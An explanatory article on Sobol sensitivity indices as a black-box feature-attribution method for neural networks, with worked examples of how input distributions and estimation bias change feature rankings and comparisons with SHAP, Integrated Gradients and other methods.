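# Sobol indices as a black-box attribution method, and how estimation bias can change feature rankings

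## What does a Sobol index measure?

Sobol indices divide the variance of a model's output among the model's inputs. Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. An input with an index of 0.4 accounts for 40% of the output's variance. The indices belong to sensitivity analysis, which traces uncertainty in a model's output back to its uncertain inputs. Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues (2008) wrote the textbook on the subject, *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer*. The indices are named after the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol', who proved the underlying decomposition in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (1990, published in English in 1993). Physicists and economists have traditionally used them. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, adapted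 them to explain neural networks that classify images and text.

A black box is a model that a user can run but cannot look into. A company that uses someone else's neural network through a web interface can send an input and read the output (one such evaluation is a forward pass), but it cannot see the network's activations or gradients. One way to explain such a model is attribution, which gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" They distinguish attribution from interpretability, which is a property of the model itself (how far a person can predict or audit its behaviour from its structure), and from explanation in general, which also includes examples, counterfactuals and rules. Sobol indices are one way to compute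 attribution scores, and they suit a black box because they need only inputs and outputs.

Sobol indices also differ from the derivative, the most familiar measure of sensitivity. In *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, Sobol' (2001) calls the derivative at one chosen input "local sensitivity" and contrasts it with a global approach that studies the model over a whole region of inputs. A Sobol index therefore describes how the function behaves across that region, which the analyst must specify.

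### Splitting the variance

Write the model as Y = f(X1, …, Xn) and treat the inputs as random. Assume also that they are independent, meaning that the value of one input carries no information about the others. Sobol' worked with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, state the same result for independent inputs with other distributions. The output then splits into a constant, a piece for each input, a piece for each pair, and so on up to a piece for all the inputs together:

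Y = f_0 + Σ f_i(X_i) + Σ f_ij(X_i, X_j) + … + f_12…n(X1, …, Xn)

The constant f_0 is the mean of Y. Holding input i at a value x and averaging the output over all the other inputs gives m_i(x) = E[Y|X_i = x], where E means the average and the bar means "given that". The curve m_i is the main effect of input i, and f_i is that curve minus f_0. Similarly, f_ij is the average output with inputs i and j held fixed, minus f_0, f_i and f_j. It is the interaction of the two inputs, the part of the output that depends on them jointly and isn't a sum of their separate effects. Larger groups work the same way, and n inputs give 2^n pieces, including the constant.

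Every piece other than f_0 averages to zero over any one of its own inputs, because the construction has already subtracted whatever would survive such an average. Now multiply two different pieces, say f_1 and f_23, and average the product. At least one input appears in one piece and is absent from the other. Independence allows averaging over that input first, and the product vanishes. Mathematicians call such pieces orthogonal. Expanding the variance of the whole sum gives a variance for each piece plus a cross-term for each pair of pieces, and orthogonality makes every cross-term zero:

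Var(Y) = Σ Var(f_i) + Σ Var(f_ij) + … + Var(f_12…n)

Dividing both sides by Var(Y) turns the right-hand side into a set of shares that add up to 1. If the inputs are correlated, the cross-terms may not vanish, and this split fails. Sobol' regarded the definition of these shares as more or less evident, and later described the breakthrough as the algorithm that came with it, which estimates the shares by random sampling, using only values of f. The algorithm can therefore be applied to a black box, whose internal workings are unavailable.

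### First-order and total indices

Ten inputs have 1,023 shares, too many to read. The usual remedy is to report two numbers per input. The first-order index is the share of variance that input i explains alone:

S_i = Var(E[Y|X_i]) / Var(Y)

Saltelli and colleagues illustrate this with a scatterplot of the output Y against X_i, with one dot per run of the model, cut into thin vertical slices. If the mean of Y changes from slice to slice, the input has an effect of its own, and the variance of the slice means divided by Var(Y) is S_i. With very thin slices, the slice means are the main effect m_i.

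The total index, S_Ti, adds every interaction in which the input takes part. With three inputs, S_T1 = S_1 + S_12 + S_13 + S_123. An equivalent formula avoids the list of interactions:

S_Ti = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X_i)] / Var(Y)

The formula measures how much the output still varies with X_i when all the other inputs are fixed, averaged over the possible settings of those inputs.

The indices satisfy 0 ≤ S_i ≤ S_Ti ≤ 1 because the variance shares are never negative and sum to 1, and S_Ti contains S_i plus other shares. The first-order indices are separate shares, so their sum is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when the model is a sum of one-input functions. The total indices can add up to more than 1 because an interaction between two inputs counts once for each of them.

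The gap S_Ti − S_i is the share of variance that comes from interactions involving input i. A gap near zero means the input acts on its own, while a large gap means its effect depends on the values of other inputs. Sobol' gives the example of two chemical elements whose amounts each have a small first-order index but whose interaction has a large one, a sign that compounds containing both elements are mainly responsible for the effect.

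A first-order index of zero therefore doesn't prove that an input is unimportant, but a total index of zero does. Variances are never negative, so if the average in the second formula is zero, every variance inside it is zero too, and X_i makes no difference at any setting of the other inputs. Sobol' also bounded the error from fixing an input at a constant when its total index is small but not zero. The mean squared error of the resulting simpler function, as a fraction of Var(Y), is never below the input's total index. If the constant is chosen at random, this fraction has at least an even chance of being less than three times that index.

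For many functions, first-order and total indices rank the inputs in the same order. Sobol' computed the shares of variance for a product of eight factors, one per input, in which the first two factors range from 0 to 2 and the other six only from 0.75 to 1.25. The first-order indices are 0.329 for each of the first two inputs and 0.021 for each of the rest. These add up to 0.784, so interactions account for a little over a fifth of the variance, and half of that comes from the interaction between the first two inputs (0.110). The total indices work out at about 0.50 for each of the first two inputs and 0.04 for each of the others, which gives the same ranking.

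### An example in which the two indices disagree

Take Y = X1 + 1.2·X2·X3, with three independent inputs that each have mean 0 and variance 1. Everything can be worked by hand.

X1 contributes 1 to the variance of the output, and the product contributes 1.2² times the average of X2²·X3². Because X2 and X3 are independent, that average factors into two averages of 1 each, so the product contributes 1.44. The cross-term between X1 and the product averages to zero, so Var(Y) = 1 + 1.44 = 2.44.

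The main effect of X1 is the average output with X1 held at x. The product term averages to zero, which leaves m_1(x) = x, with variance 1, so S_1 = 1/2.44 = 0.41. With X2 held at x instead, X1 and 1.2·x·X3 both average to zero for every x. The main effect of X2 is therefore zero everywhere, and S_2 = 0. By symmetry, S_3 = 0.

The remaining variance of 1.44 comes from the interaction between X2 and X3, whose share is 1.44/2.44 = 0.59. That share counts toward the total index of both inputs, so the total indices of X1, X2 and X3 are 0.41, 0.59 and 0.59, which sum to 1.59. In *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, Iooss and Prieur (2017) derive general formulas for Y = X1 + X2·X3 with normally distributed inputs. With zero correlation and matching standard deviations, the formulas give the same six indices.

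Ranking by first-order index puts X1 first and gives X2 and X3 a score of zero, but ranking by total index puts X2 and X3 in a tie for first and X1 last. Both rankings are correct. They differ because the first-order index measures only the effect an input has on its own, while the total index also includes its interactions with other inputs. Estimation error isn't the cause, since no sampling has taken place yet.

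Saltelli and colleagues connect each index to a decision. If a researcher can learn the true value of one input and wants to minimize the average remaining variance of Y, the first-order index is the right guide. Learning X1 reduces the variance from 2.44 to 1.44. Learning that X2 equals x leaves a variance of 1 + 1.44·x², which averages 2.44, so the expected reduction is zero. (If x is 2, the variance rises to 6.76.) If the researcher instead wants to simplify the model by fixing an input at a constant, the total index is the right guide, and X2's is high. Fixing X2 at 0 removes the product and causes an error equal to 59% of the variance. Saltelli and colleagues advise deciding what "important" means before computing anything, since each measure tends to produce a different ranking. This is awkward for attribution, because people who ask which features mattered usually have not said which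 decision they want to make.

### The input distribution and the missing sign

The example assumed inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and the results depend heavily on both. If X2 and X3 have a mean of 1 instead, with the same function, the average output when X2 is held at x becomes 1.2·x rather than a constant. X2 and X3 each gain a main effect with variance 1.44, the interaction variance stays at 1.44, and Var(Y) rises to 5.32. If the means stay at 0 but the standard deviation of X2 (the square root of its variance) is halved, the interaction variance falls to 0.36 and Var(Y) to 1.36.

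| Inputs | Index | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with mean 0, variance 1 | First-order | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| | Total | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| X2 and X3 with mean 1 | First-order | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| | Total | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| X2 with standard deviation 0.5 | First-order | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| | Total | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The function is the same in all six rows, but moving the input means reverses the first-order ranking, and narrowing one input's distribution reverses the total-order ranking. A Sobol index therefore depends on both the function and the input distribution, so an index reported without the distribution is incomplete.

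Hart and Gremaud point out that users typically have to choose the input distribution from limited data or knowledge, and they developed a method for checking how far the indices shift when it changes a little. Some inputs are not random, such as design parameters that an engineer sweeps through a range. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes the usual workaround, which is to treat them as random anyway, typically with every value in the range equally likely. Sarpong and Commey argue that no feature attribution method is free of assumptions. They discuss other methods, but the point also applies to Sobol indices, where most of the assumptions are in the input distribution.

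Sobol indices also don't show the direction of a feature's effect. Variance is calculated from squared deviations, so Y = X1 and Y = −X1 both give X1 an index of 1. A feature that raises a classifier's "cat" score and one that lowers it can receive the same index. Fel and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a variant that takes its sign from a separate test, in which they hide one feature and check whether the model's score falls or rises. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) makes the same criticism of global sensitivity analysis in general, and adds that it offers little insight into individual cases.

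### Bias, variance and sample size

All the averages so far were exact. For a neural network, nobody can work them out by hand, so the indices have to be estimated from a finite number of runs or data points, the sample size n. An estimator is a rule that turns a sample into a number, and that number is an estimate. A new sample gives a somewhat different estimate, so it makes sense to consider the collection of estimates that many repeated samples would give.

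The bias is the average estimate in that collection minus the true value. The variance of the estimator is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average (the same formula as for Var(Y), applied to estimates instead of outputs). The average squared error equals the bias squared plus the variance. A larger sample normally reduces the variance, and with a well-designed estimator it also reduces the bias.

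Estimating a first-order index from slices is simple but biased. In the original example, X2 has a true first-order index of 0. Suppose we run the model 100 times, sort the runs by X2 and cut them into ten slices of ten. The true mean in every slice is 0, but each observed mean averages only ten outputs, so the slice means vary by chance, with a variance of about 2.44/10 = 0.244. Dividing that by the output variance of 2.44 gives an estimated index of roughly 0.1. Averaging the estimates from a thousand repeats of the experiment would still give about 0.1, because a variance computed from slice means cannot be negative, so no estimate falls below 0 to offset those above it. With 1,000 runs in the same ten slices, the average estimate falls to about 0.01.

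Measuring bias directly requires a function whose true indices are known. Solís (2018), in *Non-parametric estimation of the first-order Sobol indices with bootstrap bandwidth*, used an eight-input product function of the same kind as Sobol's, with true first-order indices ranging from 0.0001 to 0.7162. Solís drew 100 samples at each of three sizes (100, 200 and 300 points) and compared the estimates with the true values. Solís warns that an estimator whose bias vanishes as the sample size goes to infinity can still have a fairly large bias in a finite sample.

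Variance is easier to notice than bias because repeated estimates differ. A biased estimator with little variance returns nearly the same wrong number every time, so it looks reliable. Whether bias changes a ranking depends on how much it differs between features. If every index were estimated 0.05 too low, the ranking would stay the same. But in the example, the total index of X1 is only 0.18 below those of X2 and X3. If the estimate for X1 is 0.1 too high and the estimates for X2 and X3 are both 0.1 too low, X1 moves from last place to first.

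## How are Sobol indices used to explain a neural network?

For a network with only a few inputs, Sobol indices need no adaptation. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, trained a small network to predict diabetes from eight measurements and estimated the index of each one from 65,536 sample points. Glucose level, body mass index and age had the largest first-order indices. As a check, they retrained the network on four inputs at a time. With those three plus insulin, accuracy on new patients was about 80%, close to the 82.5% of the full network, while the other four inputs gave about 69%. (Strictly, the check shows which measurements carry information about diabetes. The original network could in principle have relied on others.)

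Miao and Matveev consider the same approach practically impossible for the large convolutional networks that classify images. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, and changing a single pixel hardly ever changes the result. In 2021, Fel and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the settings of a mask laid over one photograph as the inputs, instead of its pixels.

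### From masks to a heatmap

The procedure explains one image at a time:

1. Lay a grid of 11 by 11 cells over the image. Each of the 121 cells is one input.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for every cell, independently of the others. These 121 numbers are the mask, and each says how much of its cell to keep.
3. Enlarge the mask to the size of the image and replace every pixel value x with m·x + (1 − m)·μ, where m is the mask value and μ is a fixed baseline, here 0 (black). With m = 1 the pixel stays as it was, and with m = 0.3 it keeps 30% of its brightness.
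4. Run the network on the masked image and record its score for the class of interest, such as "lynx".
5. Repeat with many masks, and estimate the total index of each cell from the scores.
6. Enlarge the 121 indices smoothly to the size of the image, which gives a heatmap.

Step 5 uses pairs of masks that agree in every cell except one. If the two scores in such a pair tend to differ a lot, that cell matters. Two independent draws of a random quantity differ by a squared amount that averages twice its variance, so half the average squared difference, divided by the variance of all the scores, estimates S_Ti. (This is the Jansen estimator, and at the default setting it takes 3,936 forward passes per image.)

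This heatmap covers only partly blacked-out versions of a single photograph. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, which would invalidate the variance split, but masking avoids this problem because the analyst draws the mask values independently. However, the network then has to score images unlike any it was trained on.

The baseline also affects the indices. Suppose a network recognises pandas partly by their black ears. With a black baseline, masking an ear leaves it black, so the score doesn't change and the ear gets a total index of zero. Fel and colleagues also describe a version that blurs cells instead of darkening them, which would produce different indices for the same image and network.

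In one example from Fel and colleagues, the tips of a lynx's ears matter when an eye is visible, so they stand out much more in the total index than in the first-order one.

### The signed variant

Because Sobol indices have no sign, the top-ranked cell can be one that lowers the score. Suppose the network's score is a weighted sum of the cell values, b + Σ w_i·x_i, with one value per cell. The index of cell i is then proportional to the square of w_i·(x_i − μ), so a cell that lowers the "lynx" score by 3 ranks above one that raises it by 2. A user who asks why the network answered "lynx" probably wants the cell that raises the score.

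The signed variant multiplies each total index by the sign of f(x) − f(x with cell i hidden), which restores the order of the contributions in the weighted sum. In a real network the sign is less reliable, because it comes from hiding a single cell while the rest of the image is intact. If the network can recognise the animal from the other 120 cells, the score barely changes, and the direction of the change may mean little. An important cell that gets a minus sign by accident drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

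### The deletion test

Nobody knows the true importance of each cell in a photograph, so researchers test heatmaps indirectly. The deletion test resets pixels to a neutral value such as grey, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the network's score for the class after each step. The area under the resulting curve is the deletion score. A low deletion score means the class score dropped early, as it should if the network depends on the top-ranked pixels.

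Fel and colleagues ran this test on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, using four networks. They compared their method with several others. Occlusion hides one region at a time and records the change in score. RISE uses random masks that switch regions fully on or off, then averages the masks, weighting each by the score it produces. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, so it needs access to the network's internals and doesn't work on a black box.

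| Deletion score (lower is better) | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |
| Occlusion | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.252 | 0.357 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| Sobol, first-order | 0.170 | 0.147 | 0.129 | 0.143 |
| Sobol, total | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
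| Sobol, total with sign | 0.145 | 0.114 | 0.147 | 0.141 |

The total index beat RISE on all four networks. It lost to Integrated Gradients on three of them and beat it on ResNet50V2 by only 0.002, with no reported margins of error. The signed variant did worse than the total index on every network, and worse than deleting pixels in random order on EfficientNet and MobileNetV2. Fel and colleagues point out that ImageNet photographs usually show a single object, so the region with the most variance is generally the right one. That explains why the sign isn't needed, but not why using it makes the results worse. Unreliable signs are a plausible cause, since Occlusion, which also hides one region at a time, performed badly here.

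The gap between the first-order and total indices (0.170 against 0.121 on ResNet50V2) is the main evidence that interactions between regions matter, but I expect estimation error to account for some of the gap. To estimate a first-order index, the Jansen formula compares scores from masks that have only one cell in common. For a cell with a small index, it therefore subtracts one large noisy number from another, and this noise makes the ranking more random.

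The deletion test uses only the order of the pixels, so it cannot show whether an index of 0.4 should have been 0.2. It is also insensitive to small errors in the order. If the test deletes one cell at a time, swapping two neighbours in the ranking, even the top two, changes only the point on the curve where one has been deleted and the other has not. A method can therefore get a good deletion score and still rank the wrong feature first.

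The result also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, including Fel and Cadène, 2025) computed deletion scores for over 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, using more than 2,000 ImageNet images and several replacements, including black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the replacement, and did so again on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network that splits a picture into patches.

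They also proved that the problem arises in the weighted-sum model. If deleted values become zero, the best order ranks inputs by w_i·x_i, which favours Integrated Gradients, RISE and Occlusion. If deletion adds uniform noise instead, the best order ranks them by w_i alone, which favours plain gradients. So a Sobol heatmap made by fading cells to black is likely to score better in a test that also removes pixels by painting them a flat colour.

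The reverse test, insertion, starts from a blank image and adds the top-ranked pixels first. Fel and colleagues preferred deletion because the first few inserted pixels have too much influence on the insertion score. Picard and colleagues later supported that choice when they found that about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the network's training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images much closer to normal ones.

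### The pointing game

The pointing game compares a heatmap with boxes that people have drawn around the objects in photographs. A method scores a hit if the hottest pixel of its heatmap falls inside the box for the right object. Fel and colleagues used the Pascal VOC and MS COCO collections, whose photographs often contain several kinds of object.

With the VGG16 network, the plain total index scored 87.7% on VOC and 54.6% on COCO, compared with 86.9% and 50.8% for RISE. The signed variant scored 89.8% and 55.2%. Always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.6% and 27.8%. With ResNet50, the plain index again beat RISE on both datasets, but a method with access to the network's internals scored highest.

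The sign can matter here because a picture may show several objects. If it shows a dog and a bicycle, covering the dog may change the "bicycle" score more than covering the bicycle does, and the plain index would then rank the dog above the bicycle. Fel and colleagues recommend the signed variant for such pictures and the plain one for pictures of a single object. But on the harder VOC images with ResNet50, the signed variant scored only 73.0%, against 80.2% for the plain index and 78.8% for RISE.

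The pointing game tests plausibility. It assumes that the network relies on the same parts of an image as a person would, and it may penalise an accurate explanation when the network doesn't. Picard and colleagues use the example of a network that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. An accurate heatmap would highlight the snow and fail the test. For the same reason, the test can't be used to study mistaken predictions, which are often the ones that most need explaining.

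### Masks for text

A word can't be partly present, so for text Fel and colleagues round each mask value, keeping the word if the value is above 0.5 and removing it otherwise. They applied this to two networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative: BERT (a transformer) and an LSTM (an older design that processes text one word at a time). The word-deletion test works like the one for images. It removes up to 20 words per sentence in order of importance and tracks the network's score over 1,000 sentences.

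| Word-deletion score (lower is better) | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one word at a time | 0.531 | 0.440 |
| Sobol, total with sign | 0.598 | 0.461 |
| Sobol, total | 0.662 | 0.523 |
| Best gradient-based method | 0.682 | 0.529 |

Occlusion, the worst method on images, was the best on text. A threshold of 0.5 removes half the words on average, and in a review that often includes the few words that express the opinion. The Sobol index then measures how much a word matters in a sentence with about half its words missing, whereas Occlusion measures how much it matters in the original sentence. Using the same network and sentences, Fel and colleagues changed only the input distribution by lowering the threshold to 0.05, which kept 95% of the words on average. The Sobol score on BERT fell to 0.527, about level with Occlusion.

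### Tests on newer models

Few studies have tested the 2021 method on more recent networks. One of them, *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris, 2025), compared it with LIME, SHAP and RISE on a network that detects faked faces. LIME fits a simple model to the network's responses to masked images, and SHAP estimates Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out credit. For the Sobol method, the study used an 8 by 8 grid and blurring.

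The test divides the face into segments, adds a small amount of adversarial noise to the ones an explanation ranks highest, and checks how often the detector still recognises the fake. On one type of fake, attacking only the top segment reduced the detector's accuracy from 0.978 to 0.735 with LIME's ranking, 0.750 with Sobol's, 0.813 with SHAP's and 0.877 with RISE's. Sobol came second to LIME on all four types of fake in this version of the test, and it beat RISE however many segments the attack covered. LIME may have had an advantage because it used the same segmentation algorithm as the test.

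Tsigos and colleagues then replaced masked regions with pieces of a nearly identical image that the detector took for real, so masking no longer produced strange-looking faces. Attacking Sobol's top segment now reduced accuracy further on three of the four types, in one case to 0.478 instead of 0.621. On the fourth, the result was slightly worse, with accuracy at 0.828 instead of 0.816. The unnatural images that ordinary masks create are evidently a practical problem for the method on most of these types.

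In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, the broadest recent comparison, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight image networks, including Occlusion, RISE and LIME but not Sobol. They found that rankings of methods on convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. All four networks in the 2021 deletion test were convolutional, so Sobol's lead over RISE in that test is weak evidence that it would also lead on a vision transformer. Sobol is nevertheless available for transformer language models through the software library *Interpreto* (2025), which also offers LIME, Occlusion and a version of SHAP.

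Fel has since become more sceptical of heatmaps in general. The doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports that, in tests with users, attribution methods could reveal biases in simple settings but did little to help people understand a model in complex ones. One explanation Fel considers is that a heatmap shows where a network responds to an image but not what it recognises there.

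### Scoring concepts instead of cells

This led Fel and others to develop CRAFT (2023), which computes Sobol indices for concepts. It starts from the network's activations, the numbers that a layer produces for each image. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates these as a weighted sum of a few fixed patterns, typically 25, with weights that are zero or positive. Each pattern is a candidate concept, and people interpret it by looking at the image patches where its weight is highest, such as patches of fur. The masks now multiply these weights. The remaining layers compute a score from the altered activations, and the total index of each weight measures that concept's importance. CRAFT is not a black-box method, because it has to read and change the network's activations.

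Sobol indices for concepts depend on how well the concepts approximate the network's activations. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) replaced the activations of correctly classified images with CRAFT's approximation. The network then classified only 40% of the images in the class "train" correctly. A Sobol index computed from such an approximation describes a model that behaves differently from the original.

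FACE adds a penalty to the factorisation whenever the approximation changes the network's predicted probabilities. This can change which concept ranks highest. For pictures of rabbits, the concept with the highest Sobol index was the head with CRAFT and the fur with FACE. Bhusal and colleagues also removed concepts in order of importance and scored how fast accuracy fell, with higher scores being better. On ImageNet with a ResNet-34, FACE scored 0.891 and CRAFT 0.752. This test compares two ways of finding concepts, so it doesn't show whether Sobol indices rank concepts better than another score would. FACE works only on convolutional networks, and Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether its concepts make sense to users.

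### Scoring brightness, rotation and tilt

The inputs can also be the conditions under which someone takes a picture. Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, studied a network that detects weld defects. They made 1,000 versions of one image with random brightness, rotation and tilt, then fitted a polynomial to the network's outputs.

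Generalized polynomial chaos is a way of choosing the terms of that polynomial so that they are orthogonal, like the pieces of the variance split. Each term involves a particular set of inputs. If c is the coefficient of a term and Ψ is the term itself, the term contributes c²·E[Ψ²] to the variance. The index of a set of inputs is therefore

S_set = Σ c²·E[Ψ²] over terms that use exactly that set / Σ c²·E[Ψ²] over all non-constant terms

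Once the polynomial is available, this calculation needs no further runs of the network. Tilt had the largest first-order index (0.37), followed by brightness (0.171) and rotation (0.11). Interactions accounted for the remaining 35% of the output variance. Including each feature's interactions gives total indices of about 0.69 for tilt, 0.42 for brightness and 0.30 for rotation, so the ranking doesn't change.

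These indices are exact for the polynomial, but they are only as accurate for the network as the fit is. For the weld image, the relative error of the fit was 0.057. Bahr and colleagues also studied a network that checks the emblems on BMW cars, using 100 real photographs taken under different lighting and at different angles. The error there was 0.23, and the indices were 0.403 for the interaction between brightness and rotation, 0.368 for rotation alone and 0.229 for brightness alone. With an error that large, the small difference between the interaction and rotation is not a reliable basis for ranking them.

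Polynomials can take any value, but probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so Bahr and colleagues fitted the polynomial to the logit, log(p/(1 − p)). Two inputs whose effects add up on the logit scale will generally interact on the probability scale, so the indices would be different for the probability itself.

### Scoring the components of a transformer

The most recent adaptation, Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition, applies the idea to the parts of a language model. Guo, Du and Chen (2026) describe it in *Beyond Importance* and tested it on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between words, and an MLP, a small network that processes each word position separately. Each of these 24 components, or groups, adds a list of numbers to a running total that later layers use as input.

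The output Y is the model's score for the correct next word minus its score for a wrong one. To test group g, Guo and colleagues take a base prompt A and replace the group's contribution with the one it makes on a different prompt, the donor. The rest of the calculation proceeds as usual and gives a new output, Y_swap. They repeat this for many pairs of prompts and compute

ST_swap(g) = E[(Y_A − Y_swap)²] / (2·Var(Y_A))

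A second index, ST_zero, has the same formula but sets the group's contribution to zero. The difference ST_swap − ST_zero is positive when wrong information does more damage than no information, which suggests that the group carries content relevant to the task.

On prompts that ask for facts, the first-layer MLP ranked 1st of 24 groups by its swap index (ST_swap), which was 2.31 times its zero index. Standard importance scores ranked it much lower: 9th by zeroing each group, 11th by direct effect on the answer's score, and 13th by AtP*, a gradient-based method. In one example, the prompt was "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" and the donor was a sentence about where the Cologne Carnival takes place. After the swap, the correct answer fell from 1st to 95th among the model's predictions.

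Guo and colleagues then chose donors more selectively. The index of the first MLP was 0.214 when the donor prompt had a different subject and a different relation (such as "is a citizen of"), 0.172 when only the relation differed, and 0.081 when only the subject differed. The first MLP therefore seems to carry mostly information about the relation. On another task, working out which of two people a sentence refers to, the difference between the first MLP's two indices turned negative.

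The swap formula looks like the one for a total index, but a textbook Sobol index would require redrawing the group's contribution independently while all other inputs stay fixed. Guo and colleagues instead choose each donor from the ten prompts most similar to the base prompt in their output and in how strongly each layer affects the answer. A random donor could create combinations of activations that never occur in normal use. Matching reduces that risk, but it also means the index measures the effect of a swap between similar prompts. The groups are also not independent inputs, since each layer works on what earlier layers produced, so the indices do not divide the total variance into separate shares.

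Zeroing a group can bias the estimated index above 1, the maximum for a true total index. For example, if zeroing a group always lowers Y by two standard deviations, the squared difference is four times the variance, and ST_zero = 4/2 = 2. Guo and colleagues treat any value above 1 as a warning and don't interpret that group. This check catches only large departures. A constant drop of one standard deviation would give 0.5, which wouldn't trigger the warning.

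They also derived a limit on the distance between their index and an ideal one, ST*, that treats the groups as independent:

|ST − ST*| ≤ (16·B·ε_int + 3·ε_dep) / v_0

B is the largest size the output can have, and v_0 is a lower limit on its variance in the ideal case. ε_int measures how far a swap is from a proper redraw of the group, and ε_dep measures how much the dependence between groups matters. Better matching can reduce ε_int but not ε_dep. In practice, the choice of donors made little difference to the main result. When Guo and colleagues varied the number of candidate donors from 1 to 100 and also tried random donors, the rankings of the leading components on factual prompts stayed stable.

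## How do Sobol indices differ from Shapley values, gradients and other attributions?

Most of the other methods in those tests explain a single prediction, whereas a Sobol index describes how a function varies over a distribution of inputs. The two approaches can therefore rank different features first even when both are computed exactly, so a difference between a Sobol ranking and a SHAP ranking is not necessarily due to estimation error.

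### Definitions of the rival methods

In the definitions below, x is the input to be explained and b is a baseline, an input that represents missing information, such as a black image. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) gives formulas for the first four methods.

- Saliency is the size of the gradient, |∂f/∂x_i|, which measures how fast the output changes when feature i moves slightly. A variant, gradient × input, multiplies the gradient by x_i.
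- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from b to x, then multiplies by the distance feature i travels: (x_i − b_i)·∫ ∂f/∂x_i(b + α(x − b)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.
- Occlusion is f(x) minus the output with x_i replaced by b_i.
- RISE averages the output times the mask value of feature i over many random masks, then divides by the average mask value. With on/off masks, this is the average output when feature i is kept.
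- LIME fits a linear function g to the outputs of perturbed inputs z. It minimises Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², where the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²) falls with the distance D between z and x. The coefficients of g are the scores.
- SHAP estimates Shapley values. Start from the baseline and add the features one by one. The Shapley value of feature i is the change in output when i joins, averaged over all possible orders.

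SHAP also needs a rule for missing features. Sarpong and Commey list three options: give the feature a fixed baseline value, average the output over values from a reference distribution, or average only over values consistent with the features already present. The last two give the same Shapley values if the features are independent, but generally different ones otherwise.

The table compares these methods with Sobol indices and with Shapley effects, a variance-based relative of Shapley values. The last three rows assume independent inputs.

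| Method | What it explains | Sign | Reference | An interaction between two inputs | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | One point | No | None | Affects both slopes | No fixed total |
| Integrated Gradients | One prediction | Yes | Baseline | Split according to the path | f(x) − f(b) |
| Occlusion | One prediction | Yes | Baseline | Counts in full for both | No fixed total |
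| RISE | One prediction | Only relative to the average score | Baseline | Averaged over masks | No fixed total |
| LIME | One prediction | Yes | Baseline or sampling distribution | Depends on the width σ | No fixed total |
| SHAP | One prediction | Yes | Baseline or distribution | Split equally | f(x) minus the reference output |
| Sobol, first-order | A distribution | No | Input distribution | Left out | At most 1 |
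| Sobol, total | A distribution | No | Input distribution | Counts in full for both | At least 1 |
| Shapley effects | A distribution | No | Input distribution | Split equally | 1 |

The mask version of the Sobol method is a hybrid, since it measures variance but explains one image against a baseline.

### Exact scores that disagree

In the earlier example, Y = X1 + 1.2·X2·X3, the gradient with respect to X2 is 1.2·x3. With a baseline of zero for every input, this gradient changes linearly from 0 to 1.2·x3 along the straight path from the baseline to x. Its average is 0.6·x3, which Integrated Gradients multiplies by x2 to give X2 a score of 0.6·x2·x3. The Shapley value is also 0.6·x2·x3, because X2 contributes nothing when added before X3 and 1.2·x2·x3 when added after it, and the two orders are equally likely.

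| Point (x1, x2, x3) | Method | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2, 2), output 5.3 | Gradient | 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| | Occlusion | 0.5 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| | Integrated Gradients, SHAP | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| (2, 0.1, 0.1), output 2.012 | Gradient | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| | Occlusion | 2 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| | Integrated Gradients, SHAP | 2 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| (3, 2, 2), output 7.8 | Gradient | 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
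| | Occlusion | 3 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| | Integrated Gradients, SHAP | 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

At (0.5, 2, 2), all four local methods rank X2 and X3 joint first, and at (2, 0.1, 0.1) they all rank X1 first. The Sobol indices are the same at both points. The first-order index ranks X1 first, so it disagrees with the local methods at (0.5, 2, 2), and the total index ranks X1 last, so it disagrees with them at (2, 0.1, 0.1).

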